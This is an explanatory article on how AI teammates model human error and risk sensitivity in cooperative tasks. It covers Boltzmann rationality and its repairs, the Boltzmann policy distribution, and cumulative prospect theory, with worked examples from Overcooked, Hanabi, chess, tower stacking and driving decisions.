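# Modelling human irrationality and risk sensitivity in AI teammates

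## Why an AI teammate needs a model of human error

Human-AI teaming is the area of AI research on agents that share a task with a person, such as a robot arm that helps to assemble something or a program that takes one of the two roles in a cooperative game. Such an agent usually has to act before it can observe what the person will do, so its designers give it a human model, a procedure that predicts or imitates how a person will act. The simplest human model assumes that people maximise expected reward, meaning an action's payoff averaged over its possible outcomes. Psychologists and behavioural economists have collected evidence against that assumption for decades. People turn down gambles that would pay on average, plan only a few steps ahead, and make slips. Researchers who model human irrationality for AI teammates study how to put such limits into the human model, and whether the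 agent then works better with real people.

"Irrational" has a narrow meaning in this literature. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call a way of planning irrational if, for at least one possible set of goals, it earns less on average than the best policy. By that standard, someone who takes a sure payment over a gamble that pays slightly more on average is irrational, though few people would call the choice foolish.

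### A shared task as a game

Researchers usually describe a shared task as a two-player cooperative Markov game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the game with six parts: a set of states (every possible arrangement of the world), a set of actions open to both players, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon, which is the number of steps before play stops. At each step, each player picks an action, and the pair is called the joint action. The transition function turns the current state and the joint action into probabilities for the next state. The reward function turns them into a single number that both players receive. This shared reward makes the game cooperative. For example, two cooks play such a game if both earn a point for every dish that leaves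 their kitchen.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the agent follows the policy $\pi_c$ and its partner follows $\pi_p$, the expected return is the total reward they can expect to collect together:

$$J(\pi_c,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}R(s_t,a^c_t,a^p_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step t, $a^c_t$ and $a^p_t$ are the agent's and partner's actions, R is the reward function and H is the horizon. The agent's best response to a fixed partner is the policy $\pi_c$ that maximises J with $\pi_p$ held fixed. If the agent might meet any of several partners, the best response is the policy with the highest average J across them. Both objectives depend on the partner's policy, so an agent with a wrong model of the human computes a best response to a partner who differs from the real one.

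The effect of wrongly assuming that a human will play perfectly depends on whether the human is an opponent or a partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans against a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent heads for a branch where a perfect partner would secure 8 points for them both, but the partner blunders and they get 1, the worst result available. A chess program that assumes a flawless opponent never does worse than it planned, but a program that shares a task with a human can, which is the basic reason for modelling human error.

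### Self-play and the stranger

The usual way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which the agent's partners are copies of itself. In a cooperative game, this amounts to finding the policy with the highest return when paired with itself. Self-play uses no human data, and it has produced superhuman players in competitive games such as Go.

Agents trained by self-play in cooperative games can fail when paired with partners they didn't train with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers must each pull one of ten identical levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise, so there are ten equally good solutions. Agents that train together settle on one lever, say the seventh, and score 1 every time. But if one of them is paired with an agent from a separate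 training run that settled on the third lever, they score nothing, however long they play. Now suppose that one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Two sensible strangers can both single it out and earn 0.9, whereas guessing among the other nine would earn them about 0.11 on average. Agents trained by self-play still settle on one of the other nine, because a pair that has already agreed on a lever scores more that way.

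Choosing the seventh lever is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes the term from the philosopher David Lewis, who defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem where several solutions would work. Conventions help those who share them but are opaque to everyone else. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner never met in training, without practising together first. It is commonly tested with cross-play, which pairs an agent with artificial partners from separate training runs.

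In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on a limited supply of hints to reach a top score of 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents through self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run read the hint as "play your second card". To prevent this, Hu and colleagues developed other-play, which trains each agent with a partner for whom the colour labels are randomly shuffled, so that codes tied to a particular colour stop working.

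Hu and colleagues also tested two bots with 20 members of a board-game club. People averaged 9.15 points with a self-play bot and 15.75 with an other-play bot. The sample is small and the players were not experts. The self-play bot was a comparatively good one, scoring 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but this high score did not carry over to people. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for working with humans, and their results suggest that it is far from sufficient.

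People also rely on conventions. Fukushima and Puphal measured this in Hanabi by calculating how likely each play was to fail given only the literal content of the hints, then comparing this with how often such plays failed. In 425 games by human players from an online community, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicted, against 22 points for the most convention-reliant agents in the comparison. Much of the difference came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, which none of the agents learned to exploit. The agents still scored higher than the average human game (24.16 against 18.52), so greater skill does not explain the humans' larger gap. This community teaches its conventions to new members, and casual players may well have fewer.

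Hu and colleagues note that if an agent could accurately predict what its human partner will do, zero-shot coordination with people would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions. The difficult part would then be building an accurate model of the human.

### Overcooked, the usual test bed

Most experiments in the field use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that rely on it. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. Each has six actions: a step in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or uses whatever the cook is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points.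 They repeat this until time runs out. There are five original layouts. Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Asymmetric Advantages places each cook better for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to get past each other in a loop. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither can finish a soup alone, and Counter Circuit rewards cooks who pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

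In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents stuck to one direction of travel for a given part of the task, while people had no fixed preference. The agent and the person collided until the person gave way.

Some failures of this kind come from unfamiliar situations rather than a clash of conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each layout and found that in Counter Circuit they averaged 163 points with themselves and 59 with one another. They then repeated the training with practice games that started from situations that had arisen in mixed pairings. The agents still practised only with themselves, but their average with one another rose to 140. Much of the original loss therefore came from agents freezing in situations they had never seen. This matters for any claim that a human model improved an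 agent's play in Overcooked, because practice with an erratic simulated human also exposes the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation for their own results but thought it unlikely, partly because planning agents, which have no trouble with unfamiliar states, showed the same broad pattern.

Tests with people are slow and costly, so researchers often use a human proxy, a model that takes the person's place as partner in training or testing. In Overcooked, the proxy is typically a neural network trained to imitate recorded human games. Results with a proxy are simulated, and careful studies report them separately from results with people. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, give separate figures for cross-play, human proxies and 73 human participants, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise reports one set of scores for proxies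 and another for real players.

### Helping a biased partner, or behaving like one

An AI agent can use a model of human behaviour to predict what an error-prone partner will do and choose actions that fit, or to behave like a person, errors included. These two aims are easy to confuse. Imitation is useful for creating a realistic opponent in a training simulator. A teammate mainly needs prediction, and the actions it should take in response may look nothing like the partner's.

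In an example from *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic when the light turns yellow and a human driver approaches from the other side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that turning now is worth 1 if the driver stops and −20 if the driver comes through, and that waiting is worth 0. Turning is the better choice if the chance that the driver comes through is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. The car should therefore go if the driver is very cautious and would stop 98 times in 100, but wait if the driver is reckless. If it copied the cautious driver's behaviour, both would wait until the light turned red. A person's caution can thus make a bolder action right for the robot, and Kwon and colleagues explicitly distinguish predicting cautious people from building a robot that always avoids risk.

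Chess offers a cleaner test, though only with simulated partners. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes team games in which a coin toss before every move decides whether a strong "senior" program or a weak "junior" plays it. The junior was Maia, an engine that imitates human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile on an online chess site. A senior that looked two half-moves ahead and allowed for the junior's likely mistakes took 66% of the points against a team whose senior was Leela, a superhuman engine. In ordinary chess, the same senior took only 14% against Leela. Using a copy of Maia as the senior brought no such gain. But a senior that used Maia's predictions to search through future positions did beat the Leela team, although it almost never took a point from Leela in ordinary chess.

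Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) asked pairs to describe ambiguous geometric figures to each other over 50 rounds. Accuracy rose from 81% to 93% in pairs of people and from 56% to 99% when GPT-5 played with a copy of itself. In mixed pairs of one person and one model, it rose from 54% to only about 70%. The researchers then instructed the model to write short, analogy-based descriptions as people do. Its messages became as brief as human ones, and its partners took it for a person 59% of the time, but accuracy in mixed pairs stayed well below that of human pairs. The prompt had the model copy how people write but not how they see the figures, so a deeper imitation might have done better. Carroll and colleagues similarly found that, in the game Overcooked, an agent that imitated people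 did worse with a human proxy than an agent trained to respond to an imitation of people.

The two aims overlap because people also predict their partners, and a teammate whose moves look familiar is easier to work with. This gives the designer a reason to keep the agent's behaviour readable, which is a weaker requirement than making it err as people do.

### Where a human limit can enter the model

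If the agent is to predict a person who does not maximise expected reward, its human model has to depart from maximisation somewhere. Chan and colleagues locate the possible departures in the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the value of a state to a perfect planner:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,]$$

In words, the planner considers each action a, averages over the states s′ that might follow, adds the immediate reward r to the value of what comes later, and picks the action with the highest total. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later rewards. Changes to the terms of this formula cover three of the four places where a human limit can enter, and the fourth needs no formula:

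- The reward. The model replaces r with a distorted version of it, for example one in which losses count for more than equal gains.
- The rule that turns values into choices. In place of the maximum, the model uses a rule under which better actions are merely more likely.
- The information and time available. The model replaces the true probabilities P with what the person believes, or cuts the planning off after a few steps. Slow perception and slow movement belong here as well.
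- The data to which the designer fits the model. A network that learns from recorded human actions takes in whatever limits those particular people had, without anyone having to name them.

A person and a robot are stacking cups, and the person decides which of two towers to build. The stable tower is worth 20 points and never falls. The unstable tower is worth 105 points but has only a 20% chance of standing. Its expected value is 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, so a person maximising expected points would build the unstable tower. Kwon and colleagues found, both online and in the laboratory, that most people choose the stable one.

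Each of the four places gives a different explanation for a builder who picks the stable tower. The builder may value each extra point less than the one before. If a reward of r feels like log(1 + r), one of the curves that Chan and colleagues use, the stable tower is worth about 3.0 and the gamble about 0.9. The builder may instead have been careless about a difference of one point. A tiny error in judging the odds could also explain the choice, because the two towers are equally good when the chance of standing is 20/105, or 19.05%, and someone who believes the chance is 19% is right, given that belief, to pick the stable tower. Finally, a model fitted to earlier builders would predict the stable tower because most of them chose it, but it would have little basis for a prediction if the prize rose from 105 points to 200.

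The reason for the builder's choice hardly matters for the robot's next move. The robot needs to predict which cup the person is about to take, and if it expects the person to build the unstable tower, it may well reach for the same cup. The builder loses only one point on average by not maximising, but the clash over the cup wastes time for both of them on every attempt. The reason matters more over a longer collaboration, because a builder who has misjudged the odds might change towers after hearing the true figure, which the robot could supply. A builder who knows the odds and still prefers the sure 20 points needs only the right cup.

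## Noisy choice: the Boltzmann model and its repairs

Roboticists most often model human error by assuming that people usually choose well, sometimes slip, and slip more readily when it costs them little. Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, expresses this as a formula for the probability that a person takes action a:

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\theta R(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta R(a'))}$$

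Here R(a) is the expected reward of action a, and the sum is over every action available to the person. The rationality coefficient θ (theta) controls how closely choices follow rewards. At θ = 0 the person picks at random, and as θ grows their choices approach those of a perfect maximiser.

For a given θ, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their rewards. With θ = 0.1, a person offered 21 points or 20 takes the 21 about 52% of the time, while a person offered 40 or 20 takes the 40 about 88% of the time. This pattern is partly realistic. When Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 people about driving decisions, participants picked the better action in 93% of the trials where the expected rewards were far apart.

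### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. Under his rule, each option has a positive desirability score, and people choose it with probability proportional to that score. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula if desirability is the exponential of reward, and that roboticists apply this formula to whole movements or routes as well as to single actions.

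Luce's rule gives no reason for using an exponential. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, supply one by putting a price on deliberation. Their example is an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every possible escape route. They suppose that a decision-maker starts with default probabilities p₀ and pays to move away from them. The cost of narrowing the possibilities down to some event must depend only on that event's probability, must be higher for less likely events, and must add up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets all of these conditions. The decision-maker then chooses the probabilities p that maximise

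$$\sum_a p(a)R(a)-\frac{1}{\theta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first term is expected reward. The sum in the second term, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from the default, and 1/θ is its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives log(p(a)/p₀(a)) = θR(a) plus a constant at the maximum, so p(a) is proportional to p₀(a)exp(θR(a)). If all the default probabilities are equal, they cancel and leave the Boltzmann formula.

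The tower choice illustrates the trade-off between reward and deliberation. The unstable tower is worth 21 points on average and the stable one 20. A builder who tosses a coin expects 20.5 points and has no deliberation penalty. With θ = 1, always choosing the better tower carries a penalty of 0.69 points and leaves 20.31, which is worse than the coin. The best compromise is to build the unstable tower 73% of the time, which earns 20.73 points on average and leaves 20.62 after a penalty of 0.11. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* describes such compromises as points on a curve, each giving the highest reward for a certain amount of information processing. The derivation therefore establishes that Boltzmann choice is the ideal use of limited computing power, but whether people come close to that ideal is an empirical question.

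Another derivation comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a person's reward function from their behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe each route through a road network by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and take its reward to be a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over routes would match the average features of the routes drivers took. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which favours no route beyond what those averages require. This distribution again makes each route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

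They fitted the weights to satellite-tracking data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested them on 7,403 other trips. Given a trip's start and destination, the model's most probable route matched 79% of the distance driven on average, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. None of the drivers was coordinating with a machine. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a successor of this method the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

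### Why no setting of θ predicts the stable tower

For the two towers, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

$$P(\text{unstable})=\frac{e^{21\theta}}{e^{21\theta}+e^{20\theta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

This probability is 0.5 at θ = 0, 0.73 at θ = 1 and 0.95 at θ = 3. It never falls below one half, so the model cannot predict a majority for the stable tower. In the laboratory, Kwon and colleagues' participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The model comes closest to this result at θ = 0, where it treats the builders as indifferent, but that also implies they would be as happy with a certain 10 points as with a certain 20. More data on the same choice cannot help, because no value of θ fits it.

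A negative θ would escape the bound and favour the stable tower, but only because it favours whichever option has the lower expected reward. Ortega and Braun describe the extreme case as a perfectly "anti-rational" actor who always picks the worst option.

Unequal default probabilities are a more reasonable fix. If builders would choose the stable tower 80% of the time before considering the points, then θ = 0.29 gives the observed 75%. But this default preference now explains the choice, and the designer has to learn it from earlier builders. Kwon and colleagues instead keep the exponential and replace the expected reward inside it with a value from prospect theory, which can be higher for the stable tower.

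### Near-duplicate options

The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out a different problem with Luce's rule in 1960. *Debreu's choice model* gives his objection in its familiar form. A commuter chooses between a car and a blue bus, and the city then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. The new bus should take half of the blue bus's passengers and leave the car's share unchanged. But if the commuter was equally likely to take the car or the blue bus at first, Luce's rule gives each of the three vehicles a probability of one third, so the car's share falls from one half to one third. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) describe this as the best known of the systematic violations that empirical studies have since documented.

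The problem comes up constantly in robotics, because an arm can reach for a cup along many slightly different paths. Bobu and colleagues tested the effect online by asking people to get around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw two equally long routes, and 47.5% of them went left. Another group of 37 people saw the same two routes plus two more that were very similar to the right-hand one. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, but it was 41%.

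Bobu and colleagues' repair divides each route's exponential weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are. Three similar routes then count as roughly one, so the model predicts a 47.5% share for the left. The observed share was statistically compatible with this prediction but not with the Boltzmann model's. The repair did not explain why people favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the others, and it needs a list of features to judge similarity. It also gave mixed results when used to infer preferences from 12 people who guided a robot arm by hand. In two of three tasks, its conclusions from a single demonstration were steadier than the Boltzmann model's, but they were less steady when the researchers pooled everyone's demonstrations.

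The prediction also depends on where the designer adds the noise. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share a road until a second junction. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses afresh at each junction, the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. These last probabilities change for the return journey, although the roads are the same.

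### The same mistake all game

The Boltzmann model has a more serious problem when an agent shares a task with someone for several minutes, because people have habits. A cook who walks the long way round the counter once will probably do it again, and a good partner would learn to leave that way clear. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that the model cannot represent this systematic suboptimality, meaning departures from the best action that recur in the same direction. Even if the person is modelled as choosing among entire courses of action, the formula makes the next action depend only on the current state. Once the agent knows what the person wants, the person's earlier actions don't change its forecast.

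In their example, a person walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Boltzmann model gives route A a 10% chance each day. The probability of four days in a row is then 1 in 10,000, yet the forecast for the fifth day is still 10%. A lower θ would raise that figure, but only by modelling the person as more random, when this person is highly predictable.

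### Letting θ vary with the state

One repair keeps the formula but allows people to be more reliable in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single coefficient with a function θ(s) of the state s. The probability of a course of action ξ becomes

$$P(\xi)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{s\in\xi}\theta(s)\,r(s)\right)$$

where r(s) is the reward (or, if negative, the cost) of being in state s. A cook might have a high θ at the serving counter and a low one in a narrow passage, so that the model expects slips mainly in the passage.

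The formula contains only the product of θ(s) and r(s), so we cannot tell from one person's behaviour whether they are careless in a state or do not mind what happens there. Lerner addresses this by studying several people at once and assuming that they share the same rewards and differ only in θ(s). This assumption is plausible when an experimenter has given everyone the same instructions, but less so in someone's home.

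A state-dependent θ can describe where errors cluster, but it does not capture a habit. If the cook always turns left in the passage and right is better, a low θ there predicts that the cook will sometimes turn left and sometimes right. A state-dependent θ also does not help with the towers, because a single decision in a single state still has one θ, so the one-half bound applies.

The evidence for this repair is slight. Lerner generated behaviour from simulated agents in a small grid world and recovered the settings that produced it, which shows that the mathematics is consistent. He planned to compare his model with the ordinary Boltzmann model and Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, but did not run those experiments.

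### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's repair assumes that people choose a policy and stick to it, instead of choosing each course of action afresh. The probability that a person has policy π depends on J(π), the return that the policy earns on average:

$$p(\pi)\propto\exp(\theta J(\pi))$$

This is the Boltzmann policy distribution. Before play starts, it serves as the agent's prior, its initial estimate of how likely each policy is. The agent then updates this estimate using Bayes' rule. After each action the person takes, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability of that action under the policy, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Weight shifts towards policies that match the person's choices, even if those choices were poor.

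In the walk-to-work example, again with invented numbers, suppose each person has a favourite route, which they take 90% of the time, and takes each of the other two 5% of the time. The prior probability that a person's favourite is route B is 80%, with 10% each for A and C. At first, the predicted chance that the person will take route A tomorrow is 13.5%. It rises to 62% after one day on route A and 88% after two, then levels off at 90% as they keep taking it. An ordinary Boltzmann model with the same initial forecast would stay at 13.5%.

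In the tower task, the prior would still lean towards the unstable tower because that tower earns more on average. A robot using this prior would tend to misjudge a new builder's first attempt. After seeing a few stable towers, it would learn what this builder does, but it would have no explanation for the behaviour.

The distribution is hard to compute because a policy assigns probabilities to actions in every state, and Overcooked has very many states. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that receives the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list makes the network behave as a different policy, and the list stays fixed throughout an episode.

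Laidlaw and Dragan train the network to produce policies that earn high returns and also differ from one another. They use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to increase the returns. To maintain the variety, they train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish short samples of these policies' play from samples produced by a reference distribution of policies that ignores reward. The policy network is penalized when the discriminator succeeds, which makes it less likely to settle on a few successful styles. Because they assume that people are consistent, Laidlaw and Dragan chose a reference distribution in which most policies nearly always take the same action in the same state. When they tried one whose policies acted more randomly, the resulting model predicted people less well.

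To forecast a person's next action, the agent needs the updated weights of all these policies. Laidlaw and Dragan found that approximating them directly was slow and comparatively inaccurate. Their better method draws 50,000 policies, plays out one game with each, and trains a transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, to predict the next action from the game so far. In effect, the transformer learns to recognise a style of play from its early moves. The procedure uses no human data, but the designer has to know the person's goal, which in Overcooked is a high score.

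### Overcooked: real people for prediction, a proxy for teamwork

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked together in games of about three minutes. They used the layouts Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. They mainly compared the predictions with those of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict people's recorded actions, here taken from separate games in the same layouts. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted people nearly as well as behaviour cloning. The ordinary Boltzmann model and a self-play policy did no better than random guessing.

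Part of the gap between the Boltzmann model and the other two methods, behaviour cloning and the policy distribution, came from predicting when people would do nothing. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model could score well by predicting that the player would stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan checked this with a version of their policy distribution that ignored reward. It rivalled both behaviour cloning and the full policy distribution on the complete recordings, but did badly once they removed the "stay" actions, so knowing the reward still helped. The ordinary Boltzmann model improved without those actions but remained behind the other two, and behaviour cloning picked the right action slightly more often than the full policy distribution.

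Laidlaw and Dragan tested collaboration with a simulated human rather than real people. They built this human proxy by behaviour cloning from recordings set aside for the purpose, then paired it with agents that had each been trained as a best response to a different human model. Agents trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model tended to score poorly. Those trained with the policy distribution did better in all three layouts and came close to an agent trained with a behaviour-cloned partner, though they did not always match it, for instance in Forced Coordination. The comparison somewhat favours the behaviour-cloned partner, because it and the proxy learned by the same method from the same collection of human games.

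The most puzzling result is that scores barely changed when Laidlaw and Dragan gave their agents a memory of the partner's earlier actions. The main attraction of the policy distribution is that an agent can learn a partner's habits during play. They suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. There may also have been little to learn from the proxy, since it was one network fitted to many people's games and probably blurred their individual habits together. Whatever the reason, the improvement in teamwork did not depend on adapting to the partner. It may have come from practising with a wide range of plausible partners, much as Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents improved after practising from unfamiliar starting positions.

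### What followed

An AI can also practise with varied partners without an explicit human model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, were still taking this approach in 2026, combining diverse partners with diverse environments. Laidlaw and Dragan objected in 2022 that such methods cannot predict what a particular person will do. They also argued that it is hard to include enough variety to cover real people without adding partners no one could cooperate with. The policy distribution addresses this by weighting partners according to how well they play, so its samples are varied but mostly competent.

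These repairs may also overlook what people believe about an AI's intentions. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) describes an experiment with 300 recruited workers, in which a person and an AI agent moved through separate environments and scored only if both reached the same goal, a red star or a green triangle. An agent trained with a model of what people believed about its intentions did significantly better than one trained with a model of their behaviour alone. The experiment did not test the Boltzmann policy distribution, but Laidlaw and Dragan computed that distribution with the same policy controlling both cooks, so it does not represent a person who has misread what the robot is trying to do.

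## Prospect theory as a model of the partner

The Boltzmann model and its repairs use the true rewards and probabilities and model error only in the choice. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) assumes that people respond to distorted versions of both. A human model built on CPT can therefore assign a sure payment a higher value than a gamble that pays more on average, which is needed to predict that people will choose the stable tower. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed CPT in *Advances in Prospect Theory* as a revision of their 1979 prospect theory. It describes how people choose between gambles and makes no claim about how they should.

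Tversky and Kahneman divide a decision into framing and valuation. During framing, people settle on a reference point, the outcome they treat as neither gain nor loss. They then value each option and choose accordingly. CPT's formulas cover only valuation. Tversky and Kahneman write that no formal theory of framing is available, so anyone who applies CPT to a new task has to supply the reference point.

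### How CPT values a gamble

Let x be an outcome measured from the reference point, so that gains are positive and losses negative. The value function is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

When the exponents α and β are below 1, each extra point matters less the further it lies from the reference point, so the difference between 10 and 20 points feels larger than the difference between 110 and 120. The coefficient λ (lambda) measures loss aversion. If λ = 2 and the exponents are equal, losing 10 points hurts twice as much as winning 10 points pleases.

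A second function distorts probabilities. For gains it is

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

and the function for losses, w⁻, has the same form with δ in place of γ. At γ = 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain counts as 13% and a 95% chance as 79%. People with such a weighting function exaggerate small chances and discount large ones.

The 1979 theory applied a weighting function to each outcome's probability separately. This worked poorly for gambles with many outcomes, and it could make a gamble look attractive even though another was at least as good in every respect and better in some. CPT avoids both problems by ranking the outcomes and weighting cumulative probabilities. The decision weight of a gain is

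$$\pi_i^{+}=w^{+}\big(P(\text{outcome at least as good as }x_i)\big)-w^{+}\big(P(\text{outcome better than }x_i)\big)$$

Losses work the same way, counting from the worst outcome upwards. The value of the gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its decision weight.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die. A player wins the number rolled, in dollars, if it is even and pays that amount if it is odd. Each face has a true probability of 0.17. With the parameters they estimated, the $6 win gets a decision weight of 0.24, the $4 win 0.10 and the $2 win 0.08. The $5 loss gets 0.23, the $3 loss 0.12 and the $1 loss 0.10. The best and worst results therefore count for more than the ones in between. The weights total only 0.87, which CPT allows when a gamble mixes gains and losses.

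Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and they marked which amounts they would take instead of the gamble. The amount at which they switched gave the gamble's cash equivalent. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. Each student received a flat $25, so none won or lost money on a gamble.

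The students' median cash equivalent for a 5% chance of winning $100 was $14, well above its average payoff of $5, but for a 95% chance it was only $78. They rated a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance as bad as losing $84. They therefore tended to take risks when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and to avoid risks when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four tendencies.

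### The towers again

The stable tower pays a certain 20 points, and the unstable one pays 105 points with a 20% chance and otherwise nothing. Take zero points as the reference point. With γ = 0.61, the 20% chance has a decision weight of 0.261, and the two values are

$$V(\text{unstable})=0.261\times 105^{0.88}\approx 15.7,\qquad V(\text{stable})=20^{0.88}\approx 14.0$$

So CPT with its standard parameters mispredicts what the builders do. With a rationality coefficient of 1, it does worse than the Boltzmann model, predicting that 85% of people will build the unstable tower, compared with the Boltzmann model's 73%. The exponent of 0.88 alone would make the stable tower more attractive, since the unstable tower would be worth only 0.2 × 105^0.88 = 12.0, but the probability weighting inflates the 20% chance enough to outweigh that effect.

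Now suppose that builders regard the certain 20 points as already theirs. The stable tower then has a value of 0. The unstable tower offers a gain of 85 points with a 20% chance and a loss of 20 points with an 80% chance. The loss has a decision weight of 0.669, so the unstable tower is worth

$$0.261\times 85^{0.88}-0.669\times 2.25\times 20^{0.88}\approx 13.0-21.0=-8.0$$

With the same parameters and payoffs, CPT now predicts the stable tower by a wide margin. This prediction depends on loss aversion. Without it (λ = 1), the unstable tower would be worth about +3.7, and CPT would predict the unstable tower for any λ below about 1.4.

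| Reference point | Parameters | Stable tower | Unstable tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1992 medians | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| 0 points | 1992 medians, true probabilities | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 20 points | 1992 medians | 0 | −8.0 |
| 20 points | 1992 medians, no loss aversion | 0 | 3.7 |

A designer can instead keep zero as the reference point and change the exponent. With the same probability weighting, the stable tower has the higher value if $0.261\times105^{\alpha}<20^{\alpha}$, which holds for any α below about 0.81. Published estimates of α range from about 0.2 to 0.9, so they fall on both sides of this threshold. Because the prediction depends on the reference point and the fitted parameters, a designer who takes the formulas from one study and the numbers from another may predict the opposite of what people do.

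### From gambles to a robot arm

Kwon and colleagues brought cumulative prospect theory (CPT) into human-robot collaboration in 2020. They put the CPT value into the Boltzmann formula, so the modelled person still makes random errors, but the most likely choice is the option with the highest CPT value. They rescaled the decision weights to add up to one, which Tversky and Kahneman did not do. Kwon and colleagues' value function takes the raw reward, so its reference point is zero, and they estimated the parameters from people's choices. No tower earns negative points, so loss aversion has no effect in their tower model.

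In their driving survey, 30 people recruited online took the role of a driver who is returning a rental car and approaches a yellow light. Running a red light results in a $500 ticket, while stopping makes the driver late and results in a smaller fine. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), the time to decide (8 seconds or unlimited) and how people learned the odds. Each participant answered first without any figures for the odds, then after reading how many earlier cars had met a red light (19 of 380 in the 5% condition), and finally after reading the percentage.

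At a 5% chance, accelerating costs $25 on average and was the better choice, but most people stopped anyway. In a 2021 workshop version by Kwon and colleagues, majorities of 55% to 80% chose to stop across eight combinations of these conditions. The 1992 parameters can produce this caution because they weight a 5% chance of a loss as if it were 11%. A driver with those parameters would accept a guaranteed fine of up to about $41 to avoid the risk of the ticket. Loss aversion is again irrelevant, since both options are losses and λ cancels out.

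Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted choices, where lower is better. The CPT model averaged −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3. The whole advantage came from the 5% condition, and the two models did equally well when the light turned red 95% of the time and stopping was the better choice. In a separate simulation with invented choices, the CPT model also fitted drivers who rashly accelerated at a light that nearly always turned red.

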